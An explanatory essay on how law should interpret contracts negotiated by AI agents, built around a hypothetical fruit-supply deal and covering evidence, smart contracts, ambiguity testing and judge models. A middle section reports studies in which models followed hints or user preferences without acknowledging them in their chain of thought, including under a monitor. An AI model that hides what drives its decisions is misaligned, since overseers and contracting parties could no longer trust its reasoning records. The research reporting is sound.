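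These results support the claim that agents bargain purposefully enough for the law to attribute their deals to principals. They provide no evidence about ambiguous terms, because the simulations stopped at agreement and nobody had to perform or interpret the deals. The bluffing also makes the negotiations a worse guide to what the terms mean. A buyer's agent that calls frozen fruit worthless may be reporting its principal's view or bluffing to get a discount.

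Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes another argument, by a commentator named Oliver, that anyone who sets up a program to make contracts has made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. This is a simple explanation of why the fruit firms are bound, and it doesn't rely on the agent's intentions. Someone still has to work out what the terms require.

### Bound to what?

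Hoffman's main objection to Gervais and Nay is that whether a party is bound and what it is bound to do are separate questions. Both fruit firms can accept that they have a contract and still disagree about frozen strawberries. If the words support both readings, asking how a reasonable person would understand them doesn't produce one answer. Courts then sometimes ask what these particular parties understood, and lawyers may question whoever drafted the term.

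If that search fails, courts can rule against whichever side has the burden of proof, as Judge Friendly did in the chicken case, or adopt the reading less favourable to the drafter. As a last resort, they can find that there was no contract, as in the dispute over the two ships called *Peerless*.

Hoffman also considers an approach that doesn't depend on what the parties thought. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared interpretation to writing a novel in turns, where each author tries to make the whole as good as possible given the earlier chapters. A court could choose the reading that best fits the deal's purpose, the parties' past dealings and the customs of their trade. The drawback is that two agents making their first deal have no shared history for the court to use.

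Hoffman concedes that disputes of this kind may be rare, though they are the ones most likely to reach an interpreter.

### What an agent's records can prove

Hoffman points out that if a lawyer asked the buyer's agent what it understood by "reasonable substitutions", the agent would compose a new answer instead of retrieving a memory. Records from the time of the deal are more promising evidence of what it understood, and Hoffman divides them into two kinds.

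A provenance record contains what the agent was told and did, such as its instructions, the limits of its authority, the tools it used and its commitments, with dates and signatures. Companies that build payment and commerce systems for agents are already close to providing this. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did. For the strawberry deal, it would show whether the buyer's agent assumed that frozen fruit was excluded, agreed to allow it for a lower price, or never considered the question.

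The obvious candidate for a fidelity record is the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reliable this text is. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

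Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some models acknowledge hints much more often than the first two. The rates are difficult to measure, however, and three methods of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* extended the test to 30 models, including much newer ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often but rarely acknowledged them. The study couldn't reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 figures, and its scores depended heavily on which model judged the reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models it tested reveal only a summary of their reasoning, so a firm could save every log it receives and still not have the original text.

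An experiment closer to commercial work is described in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026). They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, for example on politics or ethics. The information came either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email chain. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. Gema and colleagues then measured how often a model followed the preference without recording a decision to do so:

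U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of all answers that follow the preference, V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, and U is the share of all answers that follow the preference without stating the decision in their reasoning. If F is 0.5 and V is 0.4, then U = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher in all 15 models when the preference came through a tool. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably remove the difference. None of the tasks involved a contract, but a purchasing agent often learns what its principal wants from emails and old orders, so its reasoning could easily leave out the preference that shaped a term.

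METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives reasons to trust a model's written reasoning more in some circumstances. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it replaced simple hints with 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or a chain of inferences. In 21,272 attempts, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The models' instructions pushed them to use the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so.

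Together, these experiments suggest that a chain of thought is better evidence of a complicated plan than of how an agent understood a word. A model would probably have to write down the several steps needed to plant two contradictory statements in a long negotiation, but it can assume that a substitute may be frozen without writing anything.

### A programmer who could explain

With older software, a court could ask the person who wrote it. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, concerned trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform. B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. On 19 April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the platform with few orders, and its automatic rules made two other customers buy ether at the best available price. B2C2's software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin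 each, roughly 250 times the market rate, so B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under the common law rule, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

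The majority relied on the software being deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The relevant knowledge was therefore what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the contract was made. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a buyer. They found that he had not. He had added the 10-bitcoin price so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders to calculate a price, and to protect B2C2 if an unexpected trade occurred.

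Boonen's knowledge was one obstacle to Quoine's case. The majority also rejected the defence because the buyers' mistake was about how the platform would operate, not about a term of the contract.

This approach fits language models badly because nobody chose "reasonable substitutions" the way Boonen chose the number 10, with a reason Boonen could explain. The model's developer knew nothing about the strawberry deal, the company that built the purchasing agent may have written only general instructions, and the buyer's manager asked for fruit on sensible terms. The same instructions might have produced "equivalent produce" the next day. Questioning all three would not reveal what "reasonable substitutions" was supposed to cover.

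Part of the ruling does carry over, because the judges also counted what the person running the software learned after programming it. If a manager discovers that the supplier's agent has misunderstood a term and lets the buyer's agent sign anyway, the manager's knowledge should count, however unpredictable the model is. An instruction to keep the substitution clause vague and argue about it later would be even clearer evidence.

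If the firms had kept the model version and the full inputs, an expert could also rerun the negotiation many times with and without one instruction. If the buyer's agent accepted "reasonable substitutions" in 88 of 100 runs with an instruction about frozen fruit and in 90 of 100 without it, the instruction would seem to have had little effect on the wording. Like the hint experiments, this tests what influenced the model without relying on its explanation, but it would not show what the agreed words mean.

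### An instruction the supplier never saw

Suppose that before the negotiation, the buyer's manager wrote in the agent's private instructions that frozen fruit was useless to the firm. The agent never mentioned this to the supplier's agent and accepted the substitution clause. After the frost, 150 frozen crates arrive.

Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the instruction should not count, because a reasonable supplier could not have known about it. The buyer chose the agent and bears the risk that it failed to pass on an important fact. But ignoring the instruction doesn't make the supplier's reading correct, because the clause still has two reasonable readings. The interpreter needs another way to choose between them.

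The instruction is more likely to count under the evidentiary theory. One reason to distrust Zehmer's story was that he could have invented it after changing his mind. An instruction signed and dated before the deal doesn't have that weakness. But it proves only what the buyer wanted, not what the two sides agreed to.

The Singapore Court of Appeal discusses an English case, Smith v Hughes (1871), that drew a similar distinction. A racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample, thinking they were old oats when they were new. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he thought the farmer was *promising* old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that he thought the oats were old. By the same reasoning, a supplier might know that the buyer couldn't use frozen fruit without knowing that the buyer thought the contract excluded it.

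Hoffman's question about actual understanding can't be answered here. The instruction is part of the provenance record, so it can prove what the buyer's agent was told. But the agent may have read the clause as excluding frozen fruit, overlooked the instruction, or traded it away for a better price. Only a fidelity record could distinguish these possibilities, and a chain of thought isn't reliable enough to serve as one.

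A private instruction should not determine what a shared term means. A date on the instruction can show that it wasn't invented after a dispute began, but a party could still have written it earlier in case one arose. If private instructions counted, a buyer could give its agent a hundred conditions about ripeness, packaging and delivery, then cite whichever one became useful. The supplier couldn't have priced or refused conditions it had never seen.

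The instruction is better evidence against the party that wrote it. If the manager had written that frozen fruit was fine after a frost, the buyer could hardly claim to have understood the contract to exclude frozen fruit. Hoffman's reading of *Lucy* supports this use because, under that reading, a party could not enforce an understanding it never held.

### Keeping agents' reasoning out of evidence

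Firms could also agree in advance not to argue about their agents' reasoning. Hoffman drafts an extension of the merger clause that makes the final order conclusive evidence of the terms. Under this clause, prompts, logs and reasoning traces do not become part of the agreement, and neither side may demand them or use them to interpret it. The parties also accept that any explanation of why an agent agreed to a term, including one it generates later, may not reflect the real basis for its conduct. The ban on using this material has five exceptions.

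| When the material is still allowed | Example from the fruit deal |
|---|---|
| To prove fraud, intentional misrepresentation, or that a party made its agent produce or conceal a record | The supplier told its agent to lie about its stock |
| To show whether the order is genuine and complete | One firm's copy has no substitution clause |
| To decide whether an agent had authority, if this is disputed | The buyer had forbidden orders above $8,000 |
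| To show that the contract is invalid for a reason the parties cannot waive, such as illegality | The sale breaks a food safety law |
| To comply with a disclosure duty or order that a court refuses to limit | A judge orders both firms to hand over their logs |

The clause would exclude the buyer's private instruction from an argument about "reasonable substitutions". This would save both firms from arguing over unreliable explanations, but it would apply even if the instruction contradicted the buyer's own case. A narrower version could let each side use the other's instructions, but not its own, as evidence of what a term means.

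The buyer might use the exception for authority to introduce the private instruction. It could argue that its agent had no authority to accept frozen fruit and offer the instruction as proof. The argument would probably fail, because a supplier can rely on the authority that a principal's conduct makes an agent appear to have. A United Nations model law on automated contracting has a similar limit. As Gilbert + Tobin describe it, a firm escapes responsibility for an action it could not reasonably have expected only if the other side knew, or should have known, that the firm would not expect it. The supplier's agent had no sign of that. But even if the argument failed, the interpreter would already have read the instruction and might find it hard to ignore when deciding what the clause means.

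The records are more useful for applying the fraud exception. A scheme to mislead the other side often takes several steps, and METR's results suggest that a model's reasoning will usually reveal the steps it needed to write down. Finding no scheme in the text would be weaker evidence that none existed, especially if the firm has only a summary.

Hoffman's wording also leaves it unclear whether messages between the agents can be used as evidence. The clause replaces earlier negotiations as a source of terms, but the evidence it bans includes "deliberative logs", which could mean an agent's private reasoning or the whole negotiation.

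## Settling the meaning before performance

A clause that keeps agents' reasoning out of evidence can shorten a dispute, but it doesn't make "reasonable substitutions" any clearer. Before the first delivery, the fruit agents could also define the words, translate the deal into code, test the text on imagined deliveries, or arrange for software to fill in the terms during the season. Each method leaves fewer deliveries open to dispute, but none prevents disputes entirely.

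### Defining the words

Suppose the agents write that "fresh" means never frozen and picked no more than three days before delivery. They have then chosen between the word's two senses and set a cutoff for the vague one. Fruit picked four days before delivery would break the agreement on any sensible reading.

The definition is itself ambiguous in some cases. A crate that pickers filled over two days has two picking dates, and "delivery" could mean when the lorry reaches the gate or when the buyer's staff unload it. These ambiguities affect far fewer crates than the original one did, so the definition is still an improvement.

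Settling the meaning beforehand also changes what the supplier does. A supplier that has promised "fresh" fruit doesn't know where an interpreter would set the limit, so it has a reason to send fruit that is clearly fresh. Once the limit is three days, the supplier can safely send three-day-old fruit every week.

Rinehart (2025) points out in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* that a precise term is also only useful if one side can prove that the other broke it. If the supplier keeps the only record of picking dates, the buyer may prefer a cruder definition that it can check, such as one based on the temperature log in the lorry.

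### Translating the deal into code

A vending machine shows the appeal of writing agreements in code. In an example discussed in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019), the buyer inserts $1.50, presses C4 and gets a packet of Skittles, with nothing to interpret. Smart contracts apply the same idea to larger deals by having a program carry out the agreement automatically. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2020) notes that supporters hope to avoid the ambiguity of written language this way, and that a 1970s system for exchanging business documents electronically raised similar hopes.

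The code usually starts as ordinary text. *zk-Agreements* (2025) describes a contract with four parts: the text, the logic extracted from it, a data model that lists the quantities, and an environment that connects real-world events to the program. For the fruit deal, the logic might be "deduct $6 for each frozen crate". The data model would contain the number of crates and the price, and the environment would supply the delivery records.

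Wyse and colleagues compared code with natural language in CT-Bench, the full version of their board game with red and blue squares. The board has 16 squares, of which the start and goal are green, seven are red and seven are blue. Each player has 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones, and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every move. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so the two players can score at most 2 × (20 + 5 × 10) = 140 points together.

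There are 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, neither player can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only the blue player needs help. Six models were told to be selfish and played every board against copies of themselves.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing makes them keep these promises. Without a contract, players broke 32% of their promises overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

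A contract adds binding terms to these loose promises. Players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before anyone moves. Wyse and colleagues tested three types of contract.

| Contract | What the players agree on | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coded squares | which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf | a model turns the deal into a structured list, both players accept it, and software transfers the chips |
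| Natural language | the same | a judge model reads the whole negotiation at each move and decides whether the deal covers it |
| Coded points | how many points, up to 20, each will give the other after reaching the goal | both players accept a structured summary, and software transfers the points at the end |

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded squares, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. The points contract made little difference across all 80 boards, with both players finishing in 62% of games with it and 60% with no contract.

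An enforceable agreement in words was worse than no agreement because, Wyse and colleagues found, the players relied on it too much. Contracts in both code and natural language covered about 2.6 squares a game, or 1.3 per player, but each player needed two chips, so they still had to trade after signing. With code, they proposed 3.0 further promises a game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural language. When a model declined to trade, it gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time with natural language and 74% with code.

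The results for individual models fit this explanation. The table shows the share of games, across all 80 boards, in which both players reached the goal.

| Model | No contract | Coded squares | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama Maverick | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Llama Scout | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 80% | 65% |
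| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 68% | 29% |

Natural-language contracts hurt the three models that had done best without a contract and helped the other three. A model that already trades well has more to lose if a contract leads it to stop trading. The average of 46% combines these opposite effects, and a natural-language agreement can be much better than none for agents that otherwise fail to cooperate.

### Wording or confirmation?

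The experiment provides little evidence that code won because words are ambiguous. The instructions in both versions asked for a square-by-square deal, so no player promised "reasonable help" or "a fair number of chips". A typical natural-language term was "(2,1): I give you a Red", which is about as precise as the code.

Wyse and colleagues also found that the judge model, Qwen-3-235B, was wrong about only three of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts (0.26%). Each time, it confused a square with a nearby one that the deal covered. In one game, the players had agreed on squares (2,1) and (2,2), but the judge let the blue player move to (2,0) at the other player's expense.

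Wyse and colleagues give no matching figure for covered moves that the judge wrongly refused. Such a refusal could leave a player stuck without the right chip. But when players swapped chips directly in a second version of the game, they made almost the same number of moves under coded contracts (2.58 a game) as under natural-language ones (2.60). If the judge had often refused covered moves, the natural-language figure would probably have been lower.

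The two versions also differ in how they record the agreement. With coded squares, both players see a short list of the final terms, must accept it, and can consult it for the rest of the game. The natural-language version has no such step, so its contract is the whole conversation, including rejected offers and corrections. A player can easily see from a list of one red square that it needs another red chip, but after eight turns of argument and no list, it may remember only that the two sides reached a deal.

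The 33-point gap between code and natural language could therefore come partly or wholly from the confirmed list. To separate the effect of confirming terms from the effect of using code, an experiment could have both players approve a short summary in plain English and then have the judge model apply it. If this version did as well as code, agents could get most of the benefit by confirming their final terms, without programming.

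There is also reason for caution because the models date from 2025, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each contract. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, its finishing rate under natural-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

Code also did not improve the terms themselves. On boards where only the blue player needed help, coded squares raised that player's average score by 68%, but the stronger red player did not gain significantly from signing.

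### Where code falls short

A program applies the reading its authors gave it, even when that reading makes no sense. Suppose the fruit program pays only for crates that arrive by noon on Monday. The lorry reaches the buyer's warehouse at 11:30, but the buyer's staff keep the gate locked until 12:10. The program withholds the full $10,000. A human interpreter would probably see that the buyer caused the delay and shouldn't profit from it. The agents could add an exception for locked gates, but only if they foresaw the problem. Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may do worse in volatile settings, where nobody can foresee every outcome.

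"Reasonable" has no direct translation into code, so a programmer has to replace it with something a computer can test, such as "no more than 200 crates", or leave the decision to a person or a model. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a study of Dutch insolvency law, observes that tax rules suit code better than most law because they involve more calculation and fewer terms like "reasonable". Its own design uses a rule-based program for most of the work and a language model, aided by past judgments, for the open terms. In the fruit deal, software could count crates and calculate payments while a judge model decided whether a substitution was reasonable. This would leave the word as vague as before but let the rest of the contract run without dispute.

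The translation can also go wrong. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) notes that legal language depends so heavily on context that direct translation is difficult even for human experts. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small test in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT was given four legal statements to turn into formal logic. That model is now very old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but the human checker also missed three of its failures until writing the paper. A confirmation step like the one in CT-Bench only helps if the agents notice what the translation changed. They could easily overlook an invented default, like the one-unit minimum that the software in ContractSim supplied when a clause named none.

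When code and intention differ, someone has to decide which one counts. The Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, proposed asking what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", according to Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says*. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) describes the temptation to take a different approach and say that a coded term means whatever the program does, since a computer executes instructions and doesn't interpret them.

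Suppose the fruit program treats any crate with a temperature below 32 as frozen. Its programmer was thinking in Fahrenheit, but the lorry's sensor reports Celsius, so a properly chilled crate at 4 °C counts as frozen. If the term means what the program does, every such crate puts the supplier in breach of the agreement. A reasonable coder would recognise 32 as the freezing point in Fahrenheit and see the mistake. This reasonable-coder test wouldn't work for low-level code that even an expert can't read. According to a passage on the legal database Trans-Lex, such code means what it does when it runs.

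Grimmelmann's more basic objection is that smart contracts hide ambiguity without removing it, because a program has a definite meaning only if people agree on how its programming language works. His main example is the attack on The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. More than $150 million in virtual currency was at stake in a disagreement about what the code meant. Most Ethereum users then switched to software that reversed the attacker's transfers, while a minority kept the old version, in which the transfers stood.

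This objection is correct, but it matters less for the fruit deal than for The DAO. Two firms that use a common programming language will rarely disagree about what its commands do. They are much more likely to disagree about whether the program matches their deal, or whether the sensor's reading of the fruit was accurate.

### Testing the text on imagined cases

The agents can also keep the agreement in words and look for cases on which readers would disagree. If they find such a case before signing, they can rewrite the clause while neither stands to gain or lose money from the answer.

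*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) automated this process for rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They then asked a model whether each chatbot response in a set of real conversations with people complied with a rule.

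To imitate different readers, He and colleagues gave one judge model 12 sets of instructions based on methods that courts use. One set told it to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, another to follow the rule's purpose, and another to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. They measured disagreement about each case with

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where y is a possible answer (here "yes" or "no") and P(y) is the share of readers who give it. If all 12 agree, D is 0. If one dissents, it is about 0.41, and if they split six to six, it is 1.

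He et al. selected the five rules that caused the most disagreement under these instructions. A smaller model then rewrote them, learning mainly from cases where D was at least 0.9, which means at least four of the 12 readers dissented. In one method, the model produced ten candidate revisions a round, and the system kept the one with the least disagreement. The other method used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reducing disagreement and gave a smaller reward for staying close to the original text.

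The best revisions greatly reduced disagreement on 5,000 conversations that the system hadn't used for rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Average D before | Average D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
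| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect the right to" | "not contain any content that violates the right to" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions seem to have become clearer partly by requiring less. Readers can disagree about whether a soup recipe "opposes" torture, but they will all agree that it doesn't promote torture. The same could happen if the supplier's promise to make "reasonable efforts" to find fresh fruit were revised. A promise that it "will not refuse fresh fruit offered at the contract price" would be much easier to judge but worth much less to the buyer.

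To check for changed meanings, He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision differed substantially from the original. Most found no substantial change in the revisions shown above. The first rewriting method did badly on this check. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement that every response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers might largely agree on whether a response contains a song, so low disagreement alone is a poor goal. He and colleagues accept that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author wanted.

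Two features of the study matter especially for contracts. All 12 readers were the same model with different instructions, so they may share blind spots that another model or a human judge would not. The system also minimised average disagreement, although He and colleagues' theoretical goal was to minimise worst-case disagreement. Minimising the average makes sense for ordinary chatbot conversations, but if one kind of delivery in a thousand is both cheap and open to dispute, a supplier can choose to send that kind every week.

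Agents could also leave the text unchanged and specify how to interpret it. He et al. tested this with five models from different families. On 20 of the 56 original rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the cases. Specifying a method of interpretation usually brought their answers closer together, but the best method varied. For one rule, 11 of the 12 methods created more disagreement than they removed.

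### One round on the strawberry contract

Suppose the fruit agents test "reasonable substitutions" in the same way, with 12 readers and several imagined deliveries after a frost. (The numbers are invented.) All 12 accept 500 crates of fresh strawberries and reject 350 crates with nothing to replace the rest. Eleven accept 150 crates of fresh raspberries as a substitute, so D is 0.41. The readers split six to six on 150 crates of frozen fruit, so D is 1, and the agents can see that they need to settle first whether frozen fruit counts as a reasonable substitute.

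The agents consider two new clauses. One bans frozen fruit. The other lets the supplier send frozen strawberries after a supply failure, but at $17 a crate instead of $20. Under either clause, the readers all agree on whether frozen crates are allowed, so the test can't show which clause is better. The agents also have to consider what the crates are worth.

Suppose a fresh crate is worth $30 to the buyer and a frozen one $20. As before, after a frost a fresh replacement crate costs the supplier $32 and a frozen one costs $14. A fresh replacement then costs $2 more than it is worth, while a frozen one is worth $6 more than it costs. For 150 crates, sending frozen fruit leaves the two firms together $1,200 better off than sending fresh, however they share the money.

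Like Scott and Triantis, *AI and the law* (2024) describes a trade-off between the cost of drafting a term and the cost of a later dispute. Suppose frost comes in one season out of fifty. Under the old wording, the supplier sends frozen fruit in half of these cases, which the buyer disputes, and buys fresh fruit in the other half. Writing, testing and agreeing on a clause costs $3. A dispute costs the two sides $100 in total with a judge model, or $4,000 with lawyers.

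A clear clause then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $1 a season in dispute costs with a judge model, or $40 with lawyers. Allowing frozen fruit also gains 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,200 = $12 a season, because the supplier no longer buys fresh fruit at $32. Banning it loses $12, because the supplier now always does. The net effect for the two firms together is:

| New clause | Disputes go to a judge model | Disputes go to lawyers |
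|---|---|---|
| No frozen fruit | $1 − $12 − $3 = −$14 | $40 − $12 − $3 = +$25 |
| Frozen fruit at $17 | $1 + $12 − $3 = +$10 | $40 + $12 − $3 = +$49 |

When lawyers settle disputes, even the worse clause is better than an unclear one. But if a cheap judge model settles them, avoiding disputes saves so little that the clause is worth its cost only if it leads to better deliveries. Agents that clarify a text without asking which reading suits their principals could easily leave those principals worse off. The $12 would shrink if the firms could renegotiate cheaply after a frost, because the buyer could then waive a ban on frozen fruit in return for a discount.

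The better clause creates a new doubtful case. If another shop offers the supplier $40 a crate for its fresh strawberries, the supplier could sell them there, send frozen ones to the buyer and say that its "supply failed". A second round of testing should catch this, and the agents could then limit the clause to failures caused by weather, though a third round might reveal a dispute about what counts as weather.

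Rinehart describes a theory by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry in which even tiny drafting costs make it best to leave a contract incomplete. A contract that sets grades for fruit has to distinguish each grade from every other, so the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. Ten grades require 45 distinctions and 20 require 190, while each new grade improves fewer decisions. Costs that arise only when someone has to prove a breach don't have this effect in the theory, because the parties pay them only for events that happen. Language models should therefore lead to more detailed contracts but not complete ones, unless drafting and checking become entirely free.

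### Contracts that write their own terms

The $17 clause works well if frozen crates cost $14. If they cost $18, the supplier loses a dollar on each one. The agents can't sensibly write a clause for every possible price, but they could agree on a formula or a goal and let software work out the terms when the frost arrives.

*Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) developed this idea before language models could negotiate. In a self-driving contract, the parties agree only on broad objectives. Software turns these into specific instructions at the time of performance, using information it gathers after the parties sign. A party that doesn't follow an instruction breaches the contract, which courts still enforce. The paper's early examples include car insurance whose price changes with data on how the customer drives.

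They illustrate the idea with desks that sell for $1,000 and cost $500 to make. The parties agree to split the gain equally, so the price is $750. Software adjusts the deal when the cost changes, so nobody has to renegotiate or breach. If the cost rises to $800, the software raises the price to $900, which still splits the gain equally. If the cost rises above $1,000, the software cancels production, because making the desks would waste money.

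The fruit deal could work the same way, without the agents having to decide what "reasonable substitutions" means. In an ordinary week, a fresh crate is worth $30 to the buyer. If it costs the supplier $10, splitting the gain equally gives the contract price of $20. After the frost, fresh crates cost more than they are worth to the buyer, so the software orders frozen ones. If a frozen crate is worth $20 to the buyer, the software sets the price at $17 when the supplier's cost is $14, and at $19 when it is $18.

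Casey and Niblett compare this to agreeing in advance on the answer to every possible dispute and sealing each answer in an envelope marked with the event that calls for opening it. A judge who decides after the frost may be influenced by which firm seems to deserve the money, whereas the software applies a principle chosen beforehand. In their view, such a contract would also have made it largely irrelevant that two ships were called *Peerless*, because the software would have directed whichever delivery created the most value.

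This depends on the software having the right information. Only the buyer knows what frozen fruit is worth to it, and only the supplier knows its full costs. If the buyer reports a value of $16 instead of $20, the price drops from $17 to $15 and the buyer saves $300 on 150 crates. If the supplier responds by reporting a cost of $18 instead of $14, the software would calculate that frozen fruit costs more than it is worth and cancel a delivery that would have benefited both firms. Casey and Niblett suggest that an independent provider could use sensitive information without revealing it to the other side, but the firms could still misreport it.

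The firms may also state the wrong objective. Casey and Niblett cite the well-known example of a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which tries to turn everything into paper clips. On a smaller scale, if the supermarket advertises that its fruit is never frozen but nobody includes this in the objective, the software will order frozen fruit and damage the supermarket's reputation. Casey and Niblett expect courts to correct such mistakes only on strong evidence. They see some benefit in this, since a party with unusual preferences has to reveal them before signing and can't invent them afterwards.

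Casey and Niblett think the most important question is who provides the software. A supplier that wrote the program could hide a rule that favours itself, so they expect most firms to buy from neutral third parties, perhaps companies that now offer arbitration or insurance. They want courts to examine where the software came from and whether anyone manipulated it, rather than review each price it sets.

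Parties can game even neutral software. Casey and Niblett see an advantage in letting the parties ask what the software would order in any hypothetical situation. But a supplier that can ask a thousand such questions can find out which false report would earn it the most. Casey and Niblett favour hiding the code from the parties, but that helps only if the parties can't learn the same things by asking.

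The comparison with sealed envelopes fits language models even less well, because a model may give different answers to the same question and its developer may replace it mid-season. Casey and Niblett concede that software that learns could decide similar cases differently over time, but argue that its answer is still predetermined given its experience. That is little help to a supplier that has to buy fruit on Monday and can't predict the answer. A choice-of-model clause could specify the version, but that version can still be biased or work from false figures.

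The buyer and supplier could therefore move from arguing about frozen strawberries to arguing about the software. If the buyer suspects that the supplier inflated its costs, it will refuse to pay $19 a crate, and someone other than the software will have to decide whether the buyer owes that price.

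## How well language models interpret contracts

If the buyer refuses to pay $19 a crate, the two firms can ask a judge model to decide. Its low cost is an advantage only if it interprets contracts well. Scholars disagree about what interpreting a contract well means and about whether models do it.

### What a good ruling should match

Suppose a judge model rules that frozen strawberries are a "reasonable substitution". A researcher can check the ruling by asking several hundred ordinary English speakers whether they agree, or by comparing it with how courts have read similar clauses. If the firms settled the point in a document the model hasn't seen, that document is a better test than either. Without any of these, the researcher can still reword the question and see whether the answer changes.

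A model that gives the same answer to every question can be useless, even though it is consistent. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models each gave a single answer to all 138 of its questions about insurance claims.

A model's ruling can also match ordinary speakers' understanding and contradict the courts. In a study described by Purushothama and colleagues, Eric Martínez asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and GPT-4 questions about ordinary meaning from decided American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as often as the courts do. A model that matched laypeople perfectly would therefore have disagreed with some of the courts. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports a similar conflict in contract law. Laypeople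 tend to hold people to what the contract says, and the models did the same even where legal doctrine differs.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about reasonableness to 26 models and 500 people. The models' average answers roughly matched the people's, but the models' answers varied much less and were more favourable to governments and corporations. This bias wouldn't obviously favour either of the fruit firms, since both are corporations, but it could matter in a dispute between a shopper's agent and a retailer's.

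Arbel and Hoffman point out that what the parties to a contract intended usually takes priority over what other people would have understood. That intent is hard to establish because, once a dispute begins, each party has a reason to remember it in its own favor.

### Asking a model what words mean

Arbel and Hoffman proposed in 2024 that courts could use language models to estimate what contract terms mean, a method they called generative interpretation. They tried it on real disputes, including the one over the meaning of "flood" after Hurricane Katrina, and judged it "good enough for many cases" that now use more expensive methods. In the same year Kevin Newsom, the judge who consulted a model about "landscaping", reasoned that models should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because they train on everything from novels to comment threads.

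Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the method has two gaps. The reliability gap is that nobody has shown that the method gives repeatable answers. They re-examined the proponents' own examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often by enough to reverse the outcome of the case. They compare a single query to surveying one person with a question made up on the spot.

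The epistemic gap would remain even if every query gave the same answer, because the method might be measuring the wrong thing. A large, careful survey of breakfast-cereal buyers could establish what they believe the sun's temperature is, but not its actual temperature. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can close this gap, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning" against which to check the answers.

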